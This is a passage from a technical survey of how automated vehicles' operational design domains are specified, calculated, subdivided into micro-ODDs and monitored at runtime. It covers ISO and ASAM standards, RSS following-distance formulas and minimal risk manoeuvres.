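Shakeri's criticism is slightly unfair to ISO 34503, which does distinguish the two ideas. ISO defines a target operational domain, where people expect the system to operate, and a current operational domain, the vehicle's current surroundings. If the target domain is larger than the ODD, developers need measures to deal with the difference. However, ISO writes that the target domain will often be larger than the ODD, and soon afterwards that the ODD can generally be expected to contain the target domain. The second statement makes more sense as a requirement than as a prediction.

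The distinction also matters when an ODD leaves something out. In Shakeri's formal version, each statement limits one attribute, and the ODD contains every combination that satisfies all the statements. With three road types (motorway, regional and rural) and pedestrians either present or absent, there are six combinations, and "motorways without pedestrians" selects one. Adding weather to the model, with the values dry, rain and snow, raises the total to 18. Shakeri describes a permissive assumption, under which an ODD allows every value of an attribute it does not mention. "Motorways without pedestrians" then covers three combinations, including snow, although nobody has done any new tests.

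Under the opposite, restrictive reading, the same ODD would contain nothing until the developers specified the weather. The shuttle's ODD is restrictive, which is safer but tends to reduce the system's permissiveness, because the vehicle has to stop for harmless things that nobody listed. Neither reading helps with a condition that the taxonomy omits and the vehicle's sensors cannot detect.

In its concept paper for a standard ODD language, ASAM states that a taxonomy can never be complete, because the operating context is open-ended. An ODD description can still be complete relative to its taxonomy if it places every listed attribute inside or outside the ODD's boundary, and a computer can check whether it does.

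### Languages that computers can check

People make mistakes when they maintain long documents by hand. For example, Khastgir's text gives the number of main types of drivable area as five but then lists seven. A reader can work out what it means, but a program that has to check whether thousands of scenarios fall inside an ODD needs a more exact specification.

ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of its language, OpenODD, on 3 April 2025 and lists it as the current version. OpenODD is a data model that sets out how taxonomies and rules fit together. Engineers can write an ODD as structured text, as a spreadsheet or in ASAM's scenario language, and convert it between these formats. OpenODD can also describe the operational domain and the target operational domain. A developer could therefore describe the shuttle's route and limits in the same terms and have a program list the differences.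 This would answer much of Shakeri's objection, but only if someone had surveyed the route and recorded the ambulances.

The concept paper describes what different users want from such a language. A test engineer wants to know whether a scenario is inside the ODD, and a data scientist wants to see which scenarios a new version adds or removes. Safety engineers want to divide an ODD into sub-areas and see which failures would be hazardous in each. The paper also states that each driving feature has only one ODD, so a motorway system that works by day and by night has a single ODD with two parts.

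*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns ISO's hierarchy into templates with permitted ranges and default values. The templates are written in Pkl, a language Apple developed for configuring software. In the paper's example, a lane must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres wide, and the width defaults to 2.7 if the user doesn't enter one. The direction of travel has no default, so the user must choose left or right. When the researchers set a lane's speed limit to 31 in a template with a maximum of 30, the program did not produce the ODD and showed which line caused the error.

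Skoglund and colleagues judged their work against eight criteria of their own and concluded that it met five fully and three partly. Pkl does not keep a history of changes, the code does not refer directly to ISO's definitions, and the researchers had not yet built a way to compare two ODDs. They describe the result as a proof of concept that may contain errors.

These checks apply only to the form of an ODD, so a program can reject 31 but can't determine whether 30 is safe. Default values also bring back some of the danger of the permissive assumption. If the template fills in an attribute that nobody considered, the file looks complete, and a reviewer can't tell whether anyone chose the value. A cautious team would give safety-relevant attributes no default, as Skoglund and colleagues did with the direction of travel.

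### How much detail to include

Taxonomies and languages leave developers to decide how finely to describe each condition. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, argue that developers cannot decide this from the environment alone. Their method, from the University of York, develops three descriptions together. The operational domain model covers the surroundings, operating hours and prohibited areas. The autonomous capabilities are what the system can sense, understand, decide and do. The operating scenarios are its tasks and what may happen during them. If developers change one description, they reassess the other two.

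Osborne and Hawkins think that the obvious alternative, listing everything at the start, wastes effort and can do harm. For an office robot, the list could include the height, age, clothing and hats of every person, and the colour, texture and opacity of the furniture. Engineers may then add sensors to classify things the robot only has to avoid, or fit its training data too closely to details that don't matter.

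The researchers tried their method on robots that carry small packages around a university building. In their first, rough model, the building had rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift, the robots worked during the day, and stairs and toilets were out of bounds. A safety analysis then showed that the robots had to keep a minimum distance from people and objects, and that some objects might be hard to detect. After choosing the sensors, the researchers added to the model the angle, brightness and colour temperature of the light, and three awkward objects: a cardboard box, an office chair on five castors and a transparent container.

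In laboratory tests, no single sensor detected all three objects under all lighting conditions. Further analysis found that a robot would be effectively blind at 11 lux or below if the lights and its infrared camera had both failed. The model therefore included brightness as a number because particular sensors depended on it, and the limit varied with whether the equipment was working.

The same reasoning would change the shuttle's ODD. Rain matters mainly because it makes the road slippery and obscures the sensors. Osborne and Hawkins would measure these effects directly because reliable instruments exist for both, whereas a weather forecast for an exact location may come too late. A friction limit would also cover roads made slippery by wet leaves, which a rainfall limit misses.

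The York researchers would move the shuttle's speed limits out of the description of its domain, because they consider limits on a system's behaviour to be safety requirements. ISO includes the automated vehicle among the dynamic elements. Shakeri defines the operational domain as physical surroundings, but still includes the vehicle's speed in the example ODD. The York view is clearer for measuring coverage, because it separates the conditions a shuttle encounters, such as rain, from the speed it controls.

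Splitting each of six attributes into three bands gives 729 combinations, and splitting each into five gives 15,625. The York approach suggests adding a boundary only where the system's behaviour or the evidence for its safety changes. The shuttle slows down in the rain, so its developers have a reason to separate wet from dry, but they may have none to separate 15 °C from 20 °C.

Osborne and Hawkins allow the model to be rough but require the safety analysis to be complete, which is a weakness because analysts are more likely to miss a hazard that the model doesn't suggest. The word "furniture" would not lead everyone to think of a transparent container, so somebody has to know the sensors' weaknesses already. The York team had also tried the method on only one application, had done the modelling by hand, and had yet to integrate it with wider safety engineering.

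### Calculating an ODD from data

Some limits are hard even for experts to write down because conditions interact. For instance, a safe landing speed depends on both weather and visibility. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center therefore calculate these limits from recorded conditions. Their six-step method treats each record as a point in a space with one dimension for each measured quantity.

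1. Separate the records that belong inside the ODD from any that are known to lie outside it, and set aside some of the inside records for step 6.
2. Merge inside records that are too close together for the recording equipment to distinguish, so that repeated visits to one condition do not distort the boundary.
3. Treat each remaining inside record xᵢ as an anchor, and give every condition x a score for its closeness to that anchor: αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / vᵢₖ). The score is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The width vᵢₖ is larger where anchors are close together, so an isolated record supports only a small region.
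4. Combine the scores from all n anchors: α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − αₙ(x)). Two anchors with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.
5. Check the records from outside the ODD. If any scores above a chosen maximum, narrow the anchor that contributes most, and repeat until none does.
6. Use the records set aside in step 1 to choose a threshold ζ. A condition is inside the ODD if α(x) ≥ ζ.

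In the last step, developers choose how often they are willing to exclude a valid condition. If they choose 10%, a future record from inside the ODD has at most a 10% chance of falling below the threshold, if it comes from the same source as the records they set aside. This guarantee does not limit how often the method accepts a condition it should exclude, which is usually the more dangerous error.

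Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial ODDs whose true shape they knew, and compared it with a convex hull, the shape a tight wrapping would form around all the points. They scored each result by its overlap with the true region, with 1 being a perfect match. For an ODD made of two separate discs, their method scored 0.855 and the hull scored 0.488 because it filled the space between the discs. On a ring, the scores were almost equal, although the hull wrongly included the hole in the middle.

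The method did worse in five dimensions, where it accepted 86% of the points outside the true region when using a fixed threshold of 0.5. Choosing the threshold as in step 6 largely solved this, excluding between 93.6% and 99.8% of outside points in trials on three artificial ODDs, including the five-dimensional one.

The researchers then used data for an aircraft collision avoidance system, with 622,110 anchors for its vertical component and 385,925 for its horizontal one. Earlier research had defined the ODDs, so the researchers could check their results against them. With the threshold set for 10% exclusions, more than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the known ODDs. But it accepted only 59% of the valid test points for the vertical component and 46% for the horizontal one, because the data did not cover large areas of the known ODDs. A system restricted to these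 calculated limits would be kept out of many conditions in which it could validly operate.

In another test, the researchers removed a dangerous region where two aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points there, compared with 4.2% for the new method. When they supplied points from the region as examples of what to exclude, the error fell to 0.55%.

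The calculated boundary shows where data exist, not where the system is safe. If the shuttle's test fleet drove over wet leaves every October and avoided accidents only by luck, the ODD would still include wet leaves. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the method as a supplement to expert judgement. They did not test what happens when conditions change after development or when people mislabel the records.

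Recorded data could usefully supplement the shuttle's written ODD. The written ODD allows rain of 5 mm/h, light of 1,000 lux, visibility of 150 metres and a temperature of 4 °C, so it also allows all four at once. Each condition may be well tested on its own, but recorded data would show whether anyone had ever driven the shuttle in all four together.

### Conditions that people do not name

Even a precise and well-tested ODD uses categories that make sense to people, but a learned perception system may not use the same ones. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, give the example of an image-recognition network that mistook street art on a building for a bus. An ordinary ODD for a dry city street in daylight would not mention murals. They also cite the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test vehicle killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.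 The driving system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and losing information about the person's path.

Conditions that are difficult for human drivers, such as fog and rain, may be less difficult for a particular network. Developers who rely on human intuition may therefore restrict a vehicle where it works well and overlook conditions in which it fails. Ryan and McDermid think that adding detail to the written ODD or collecting more training data will fix some gaps but give developers false confidence about the rest.

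Ryan and McDermid propose using the written operational design domain to design and train the network, then probing the trained network to find out where it actually works. Engineers would include any gaps in the safety analysis, and retrain the network only if a gap was serious and they had no better way to deal with it. The main obstacles are that somebody has to translate the network's internal representation into terms a safety engineer can use, and that each round of retraining may change where the network works. Ryan and McDermid report no experiment and are unsure how feasible their proposal is.

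Calculating the ODD from data does not close this gap, because people still choose which quantities to record. Measurements of rainfall and light, for example, do not show whether there is a mural. Researchers could in principle apply the calculation to the images themselves, but an image has thousands of dimensions, and the method already needed care with five dimensions.

"Dry road in daylight" may therefore be a sensible part of the shuttle's ODD for planning tests and still contain scenes that the perception system misreads. Making the part smaller might not help, since two streets with the same light and weather can differ in a detail that the system misreads, such as a mural. The developers would also need evidence about which kinds of image cause errors, and a second type of sensor that does not make the same mistakes.

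### Uses outside road transport

Aviation has adopted the ODD most formally. Christensen and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses a definition similar to the one for cars but applies it to any AI-based system. Other researchers have written ODDs for trains and ships, and Skoglund and colleagues plan one for forestry.

Farm machinery would need a similar adaptation. Entries on lanes and junctions are of little use for a driverless tractor, but its developers would have to set limits for slope, soil, crop height and dust. A farmer can also control who enters a field, much as a mine operator controls who enters a haul road. For a general AI system such as a chatbot, the equivalent conditions would be the kinds of user, language and request. These are harder to measure than rainfall, and a user can move from one kind of request to another within a single sentence.

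## Dividing by physical conditions and choosing the right part while driving

The hospital shuttle may travel at 20 km/h in the dry but only 12 km/h in rain, so its developers have already divided its environment by physical conditions. This has an advantage over broad labels such as "city streets", because speed, grip and slope determine a vehicle's stopping distance. If engineers can put limits on these quantities, they can calculate the worst outcome within the limits and prove that the vehicle will still avoid a collision.

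*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) proposes dividing the ODD into many micro-ODDs, each with strict numerical bounds, and proving a safety property in each. The vehicle would select the micro-ODD that matches its surroundings as it drives. Intel funded the research and employed one of the three authors, and its test vehicles used the safety rules that the paper analyses.

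### A formula for following distance

The safety rules are called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), and researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye published them in 2017. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the subject, RSS is less a method of driving than a way to break safety down into conditions that engineers can check. One rule covers a car that follows another. The follower has to stay far enough back to stop in time if the car in front brakes suddenly, and the minimum distance is:

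d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The symbols mean:

- v is the speed of the rear car and u is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the time that the rear car takes to respond.
- a is the greatest acceleration of the rear car during that time.
- b is the weakest braking that the rear car may be capable of.
- B is the strongest braking that the front car may be capable of.

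The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, assuming it is still accelerating. The third term is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds and the rear car may be accelerating at 0.3 g, where 1 g is 9.81 m/s². If both cars brake at 0.7 g, as on a good dry road, the minimum gap is 12.5 + 0.4 + 51.0 − 45.5, or about 18 m. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 g, while the front car still brakes at 0.7 g, the rear car's braking distance rises from 51 m to 714 m and the minimum gap rises to about 680 m. This slightly overstates the gap, since tyres that can brake at only 0.05 g can't accelerate at 0.3 g. With acceleration also limited to 0.05 g, the gap is about 617 m.

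Two cars on the same stretch of road can have very different grip. In an example from Koopman and colleagues, the front car brakes in tracks that other traffic has cleared of snow, while the car behind is slightly to one side, with its tyres on ice. An average friction value for the road would therefore be of little use to either car.

The original formula compares only the places where the two cars come to rest, and Koopman and colleagues found that it misses some crashes. Suppose the front car can brake at only 0.3 g and the rear car brakes at 0.6 g. The rear car needs so much less room to stop that the formula gives a negative number, which would allow the cars to drive bumper to bumper. But the rear car gains on the front car during the response time and would hit it before its better brakes took effect. When the rear car has better brakes and is the faster of the two at the end of the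 response time, the minimum must therefore also be at least:

d = (v − u)ρ + ½(a + B)ρ² + w² / 2(b − B)

Here w is the speed at which the rear car is closing on the front car when it starts to brake. In this example the correction is only 2.2 m, but the error mattered because RSS is supposed to provide a proof.

### Why one worst case makes a vehicle unusable

A vehicle that always left the gap required on ice would not have to recognise ice, but a lane of such vehicles would carry far less traffic. If cars are 5 m long and travel at 25 m/s, a lane carries about 130 cars an hour with gaps of 682 m, compared with about 2,800 with gaps of 27 m. Other drivers would also keep moving into the gap, and the vehicle would have to drop back each time.

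Even 682 m is not the worst case, because on a downhill slope gravity works against the brakes. If the coefficient of friction is 0.1 and the gradient is 10%, gravity cancels the braking force and the car cannot stop, so no following distance is enough. Bends also reduce braking, because tyres that are turning the car have less grip left to slow it. In the most extreme example from Koopman and colleagues, a car leaves a large gap before descending into an icy valley and slides to the bottom. The car in front, which has already slid partway up the far side, then slides back down and hits the follower.

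How hard each vehicle can brake is also uncertain. Most cars can't brake harder than 1 g, but the owner of the car ahead may have fitted better tyres or brakes, and the follower has no reliable way to know. The follower's own brakes may be hot, worn or wet from a puddle.

Koopman and colleagues rejected the idea of replacing the formula's fixed values with probability distributions, because the result would no longer be a proof. They also rejected using a "worst case" that is only probably the worst, because they thought it would hide the uncertainty.

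### Dividing the ODD into micro-ODDs

They proposed instead to calculate a separate worst case for each part. The table shows some of their results, in metres, for the same speeds, response time and acceleration as above. Each cell gives the distance for one micro-ODD when the rear car brakes at the bottom of its range and the front car at the top of its own.

| Front car's braking | Rear car 0.05–0.1 g | Rear car 0.1–0.3 g | Rear car 0.4–0.5 g | Rear car 0.6–1.0 g | Rear car over 1 g |
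|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.3 g | 621.0 | 263.8 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.6–0.7 g | 681.7 | 324.5 | 56.6 | 26.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 | 338.2 | 70.3 | 40.5 | 16.7 |
| Over 1 g | 727.2 | 370.0 | 102.2 | 72.4 | 48.6 |

Both earlier examples belong in the row for 0.6–0.7 g. The icy case matches its cell exactly. The dry case needed about 18 m, but its cell requires 26.9 m because the cell also covers followers that can brake at only 0.6 g. Wide cells therefore require some cars to keep a larger gap than they need. The bottom row has no upper limit on the front car's braking, so the calculation treats that car as stopping instantly, and even a follower with excellent brakes has to stay 48.6 m back.

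A micro-ODD can also specify objects, manoeuvres and faults of the kinds Koopman and Fratrik list. Engineers can test each micro-ODD by reproducing its calculated worst case on a track.

The parts can differ in size. Koopman and colleagues suggest very narrow ones for common situations, such as travelling at 54 to 56 mph on a flat, dry, divided highway. Icy hills could share one broad part, since the vehicle must be cautious on any of them. Developers could start with a vehicle that drives in many conditions at less than 20 km/h, then add faster parts as they complete the proofs and tests for each.

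One or more "defensive" regions outside the ODD would cover situations where events have forced the vehicle out of its designed conditions. In most of these regions the vehicle would stop, but developers could prepare more specific responses to failures they had anticipated. The vehicle would respond as well as it could, but without the guarantee that the other parts provide. Like the "everything else" category, defensive regions make the coverage nominally complete but provide no evidence of safety.

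### Where to make the cuts

Koopman and colleagues give four considerations for placing the boundaries between parts, the most important of which is permissiveness. A boundary is worthwhile only if it allows a much shorter following distance in a common situation. For a front car that brakes at 0.6–0.7 g, merging the 0.5–0.6 g and 0.6–1.0 g columns would raise the distance on good roads from 26.9 m to 38.8 m, so they are worth keeping separate. Splitting the iciest column at 0.075 g would reduce the distance in its less icy half to about 444 m, still too long for a busy motorway. Driving slowly helps much more. At 5 m/s, the car on 0.05 g ice needs a gap of only about 29 m, so a practical system would also have to divide its parts by speed.

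The right part also depends on how stable the conditions are. If the map shows a flat road and the forecast is dry, the vehicle can use a part that assumes both will continue. In freezing weather it needs a part that allows for patches of ice. It may also need to switch parts early, for instance by slowing down before a bridge, because bridges freeze before the road on either side.

Dividing the operating environment helps only if the vehicle can tell which part it is in, which is difficult. *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (Hariharan, Basiri and Singh, 2026) describes an attempt to detect snow and ice from an ordinary car's signals, such as wheel speed, torque and acceleration, during steady cruising. The data covered about 10 hours of driving on snow or ice and 20 hours on dry or damp roads. The better model correctly classified 92%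 of the slippery samples and 98% of the others. Its output lagged changes in the road surface by about three seconds because it averaged recent outputs to keep them steady.

These results are probably optimistic. The samples overlapped in time, so nearly identical stretches of the same drive could appear in both the training and the test data. Hariharan and colleagues also left out slush, wet roads and transitions between surfaces. They omitted wet roads partly because tyres behave much the same on wet and dry surfaces until the car brakes or turns hard. On the trip between two cities, a cruising car can therefore barely detect the boundary between dry and wet motorway from how its tyres behave. Cameras and rain sensors can help, and Koopman and colleagues suggest that a vehicle might brake occasionally to test its brakes.

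Other vehicles or roadside equipment could report ice before a car reaches it. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) describes a method that estimates friction from recorded data after a drive and outperforms common methods that work during the drive. Connected cars could share the resulting map. However, a map that was accurate yesterday may be wrong this morning, and an empty road may have no recent data. Koopman and colleagues would therefore treat such reports as evidence rather than fact.

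These considerations can conflict. Dividing dry roads from wet ones would save a lot of space on dry days, but the vehicle may not reliably detect whether the road is wet. Developers then have to add a sensor, leave a margin or give up the division.

### Choosing the active part

The vehicle continuously estimates its operating conditions and switches between parts as they change. Koopman and colleagues propose a Bayesian method, in which the vehicle starts with a prior probability for a danger and updates it as evidence arrives. Their main example is a child running out from between parked cars. The vehicle would hardly move if it treated every parked car as hiding a child, so it could instead rate the risk as low in the middle of the night and moderate when children are nearby. If a ball rolled into the street, the vehicle would slow to a crawl because a child may be chasing it.

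At Hariharan and colleagues' detection rates, the chance of ice after a detector's report depends on the prior chance of ice. Suppose a bridge has a 10% chance of being icy. If the detector reports good grip, that chance falls to about 0.9%. On a mild evening with a prior chance of 1 in 1,000, the same report lowers it to about 1 in 12,000. A report of ice that evening would be wrong about 96% of the time, because false alarms would greatly outnumber correct detections.

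The vehicle needs a rule that keeps it in a cautious part until the probability of danger falls below some threshold, rather than one that chooses the most probable part. In the example, the bridge is almost certainly not icy after the first report, but a 0.9% chance of ice is far too high for a gap of 27 m. Repeated readings may not lower the probability much, since whatever caused the detector's first error may still be there a second later.

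Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of managing these transitions and a full Bayesian network to future work. They also said that balancing the cost of instruments against the burden of self-tests might need much more research. Their paper contains calculations and illustrations but no trial of a vehicle choosing between micro-ODDs.

### How the uncertainty moves into recognition

Koopman and colleagues anticipate the objection that their method is "just shuffling uncertainty around". They reply that it lets engineers prove safety within the active part separately from the question of whether the vehicle has selected the right part. That question remains uncertain, but they argue that it is easier to deal with on its own. The separation is useful, but the risk of selecting the wrong part can easily account for most of the total risk.

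Suppose a vehicle has 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour, or one in 100 million hours, when the right part is active. The wrong part is active for one hour in 10,000, and the vehicle then has 10⁻³ collisions per hour. Its overall rate is:

0.9999 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.0001 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁷ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷

The recognition error contributes 10⁻⁷, ten times the figure the developers worked to assure. Even if they proved that the vehicle never crashed in the right part, the total would fall only from 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁷. To make the two contributions equal, they would have to reduce the time in the wrong part to one hour in 100,000.

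Even one hour in 10,000 is a demanding target, because it allows only 0.36 seconds of error per hour of driving. A detector that is three seconds late in recognizing a slippery road uses more than eight hours' allowance each time. Errors are also most likely when conditions are bad or changing, which is when choosing the wrong part is most dangerous.

The danger depends on which parts the vehicle confuses. If the vehicle assumes the rear car can brake at 0.6 g when it can brake at only 0.5 g, the gap is about 12 m too short. If the vehicle mistakes ice for a dry road, the gap is more than 650 m too short. Mistaking a dry road for ice doesn't leave the gap too short, but the vehicle may slow sharply for no visible reason and surprise the driver behind. *Road Grip Uncertainty Estimation Through Surface State Segmentation* (2025) uses the lower end of the range in which the true grip probably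 lies, which makes dangerous overestimates of grip less common but overcautious underestimates more common.

Developers can therefore reduce the risk from recognition errors either by making the errors rarer or by leaving margins between parts so that the errors do less harm. If margins reduced the collision rate in the wrong part from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per hour, they would help as much as making errors ten times rarer. Both options are likely to cost more than refining a proof about the right part, but they have a much larger effect.

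### How monitors detect the edge of the ODD

A vehicle also has to recognise when none of the parts of its ODD applies. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) covers this problem for driverless lorries that run between depots on motorways and slip roads, but not in heavy snowfall. It treats some exits from the ODD as inevitable in an open context. The developers then have to support three claims: that the lorry measures its conditions correctly, recognises when they are outside the ODD, and responds with a manoeuvre that brings it to a minimal risk condition.

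If the lorry fails to detect heavy snow, it starts no manoeuvre, because the monitor still classifies the weather as permitted. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* therefore suggests tracking how often the lorry misses snowfall and how often a manoeuvre that starts reaches a minimal risk condition. The lorry has no record of the snow it missed, so the operator would need independent records, for instance from weather stations, to measure the first rate. If that rate were too high, the developers could restrict the ODD or change the sensors.

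A monitor can also raise false alarms, which reduce permissiveness and cause unnecessary stops. This can happen when it combines readings that are each slightly wrong, or applies a fixed limit where that limit doesn't matter. Some researchers therefore use probabilities. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) built a Bayesian network for automated valet parking. The network uses observed conditions such as light, fog and rain to estimate how reliable the car's object detector is at that moment, and how uncertain that estimate is.

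They also refined the ODD's boundaries by having an algorithm learn rules from simulation records. People need to check rules learned this way, because two of the published ones conflict. Given the same light, visibility and sun angle, one rule places any speed above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while another places speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if the rain is light enough. Under those conditions, a car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain would be both outside and inside the ODD.

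Building a separate detector for every condition in a long taxonomy takes a lot of work. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) explores instead using vision-language models that can interpret an image without special training for the task. This could let a monitor check more conditions. Developers would still have to establish how often the model misses each condition, and they would have few examples of the rare ones.

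### When the limits of the ODD and the learned component differ

Even a monitor that measures every condition correctly can miss a failure, because a learned component may fail for reasons that the ODD does not describe, as with the mural that a network mistook for a bus. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes two ways this happens. The training data may include too few examples from part of the ODD, such as only a few images of a rare traffic sign. Or the data may be adequate, but the network still fails to learn the sign because of how engineers trained it.

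*Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) compared two learned driving systems in a simulator, using 100 runs for each task and set of conditions. Conditions were acceptable for a system if it broke its safety rules in less than 5% of runs. One system converted camera images directly into driving actions, and failed this test in all 27 combinations of weather and light. The other first estimated quantities such as the distance to the car ahead. Although its distance estimates also had to be accurate, it was acceptable for lane following at noon and sunset in cloud, light or medium rain, and light fog. An ODD based only on weather would have been the same for both systems.

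The best recent evidence on this mismatch comes from aviation. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the permitted range for landing.
- The data monitor checked whether the image's brightness, colour saturation, detail and number of edges resembled those of the training images.
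- The model monitor checked whether values inside the network resembled those it produced when it was right.

The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic images used. The first three columns below are percentages of all the images. The last column, which can be calculated from the others, is the error rate among the images that each monitor accepted.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
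|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Data | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Model | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together, the monitors roughly halved the number of errors that got through, but largely by rejecting about 41% of all the images. Among the images they accepted, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The ODD monitor did little better than rejecting the same number of images at random, so knowing that an image was inside the ODD was almost no help in predicting whether the network was right.

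The experiment has important limitations. The dataset had no weather information, so the ODD monitor could check only geometry, and the network was small and had a high error rate to begin with. A fuller ODD monitor might do better. In another test, the researchers degraded the images without changing the recorded position of the aircraft, so the ODD monitor could not detect the damage. The data monitor rejected every image with medium or heavy defocus blur, including many that the network had handled correctly. With a medium frost effect, it caught only about a sixth of the errors. Dario and colleagues concluded that the monitors caught different kinds of problem but rejected too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

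*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) instead starts with the conditions in which an object detector works reliably and turns them into an ODD that people can read. This should bring the ODD's limits closer to the detector's, but only for conditions that someone has recorded.

### When conditions change during a manoeuvre

A vehicle can select the right part and still be in danger moments later. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* describes a car following another at a distance that is safe in dry weather. When it starts to rain, that distance is no longer safe, although neither driver has done anything wrong.

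The table of following distances shows how large the shortfall could be. On a dry road the gap might be 26.9 m, but the rear car needs 56.6 m if rain reduces its braking to 0.4 g. If it slows to 23 m/s, it needs only about 43 m, and it then takes roughly eight seconds to open the gap. During that time, an emergency stop by the car in front could cause a crash. Fraunhofer proposes two thresholds for deciding whether the car can continue or must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, one for its remaining braking and one for the time it needs to become safe again.

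The car has even less time if the surface changes while it is braking. From 25 m/s, a car that brakes at 0.7 g stops in about 46 m. If it meets ice after 25 m and its braking falls to 0.05 g, it is still travelling at about 17 m/s and needs another 287 m to stop. Switching to the micro-ODD for ice at that point doesn't help, because it is too late to leave a longer gap.

The choice of part must therefore reflect conditions over the whole distance the vehicle may need to stop, not just the road under its wheels. This makes an intermediate part, for isolated patches of ice, attractive in freezing weather. If the patches are no longer than 20 m and the braking car meets only one, the patch adds only about 19 m to its stopping distance, so this part could be much more permissive than one for continuous ice. But its proof would depend on limits to the length and number of patches, and somebody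 would have to justify those limits.

Some changes are impossible to anticipate. Koopman and colleagues mention roads that freeze suddenly, a boulder that stops the car in front more abruptly than its brakes could, and a lorry that spilled slime eels across a highway. A car may also cut in from the next lane and take up most of the gap to the car in front. The proof for a micro-ODD assumes that no such events happen, so developers must estimate their probability separately and add it to the risk from recognition errors.

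### Leaving the ODD and reaching a minimal risk condition

If a vehicle leaves one part and another covers the new conditions, it can slow down, increase its distance and continue. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes a broader shift toward this approach, in which monitors limit what the vehicle attempts before its normal performance becomes unsafe. The vehicle needs to reach a minimal risk condition when no part applies or when it can't adapt quickly enough.

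Stopping safely can be difficult because the vehicle may already be in conditions its designers did not intend it to handle. If it leaves its ODD because fog has blinded its sensors, it has to find a safe place to stop in the same fog. The boundary of the ODD should therefore come well before the point where the vehicle can no longer stop safely.

In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue that braking without examining the surroundings does not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end safely. Some of the same researchers had earlier found in simulations that braking in a straight line on an urban road could be unsafe when another vehicle was following.

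Their main example is a car that can't drive through roadworks by itself and calls a remote operator. If the connection fails halfway through, the operator can't steer, and the automated system is outside its ODD. The car may then hit a worker or brake so hard that another vehicle runs into it. Brettin and colleagues would allow the car to drive only where a dedicated onboard system could complete a minimal risk manoeuvre without the operator. This restriction is sensible and would apply equally well to a micro-ODD, though it could exclude a long bridge with no hard shoulder even if the car drove well on it.

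The place where a car stops may itself be dangerous. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons why a private automated car might have to stop, including sudden ice, patches of fog and missing road markings. They regard stopping in a motorway lane as generally unsafe and stopping on the hard shoulder as usually the best option, although even that may be riskier than society accepts. Stopping is usually less dangerous on urban and rural roads, because the speed difference between the stopped car and other traffic is smaller.

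The car must also get moving again, which means crossing back over a boundary. A car that stopped because of heavy rain is back inside its ODD once the rain eases, but it may still have to join fast traffic from a standstill. European rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after self-checks or a human operator confirm that the cause has gone. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed requirements for how it should then rejoin traffic, or for what should happen if the cause remains. An operator may then have to choose between leaving the car in a dangerous place and moving it in conditions it can't handle. Kröger and Brettin suggest preventing this by changing the ODD to exclude places where the car's only available stop would be unacceptably dangerous.

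## Proving that safety in each driving situation gives safety overall

Bozga and Sifakis divide driving by traffic situation instead of by physical conditions, because a car that keeps a safe distance on a wet road still has to join main roads, change lanes and cross junctions. They prove that if every vehicle handles three types of situation safely, and several assumptions hold, no two vehicles will collide, whatever routes they take. Unlike the work on micro-ODDs, their proof covers moving between parts, but it depends heavily on its assumptions.

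### Three types of situation

At each moment, the autopilot in this design receives what Bozga and Sifakis call a driving configuration. It contains the vehicle's own position and speed, the vehicles and signals ahead on its route as far as it can see, and any vehicle approaching on a road that meets the route. There are three types:

- In a road configuration, no junction is in view, so the vehicle has to deal only with what is ahead of it.
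- In a merging configuration, its route joins a road or lane where other traffic has priority.
- In a crossing configuration, its route crosses a junction that other vehicles can enter.

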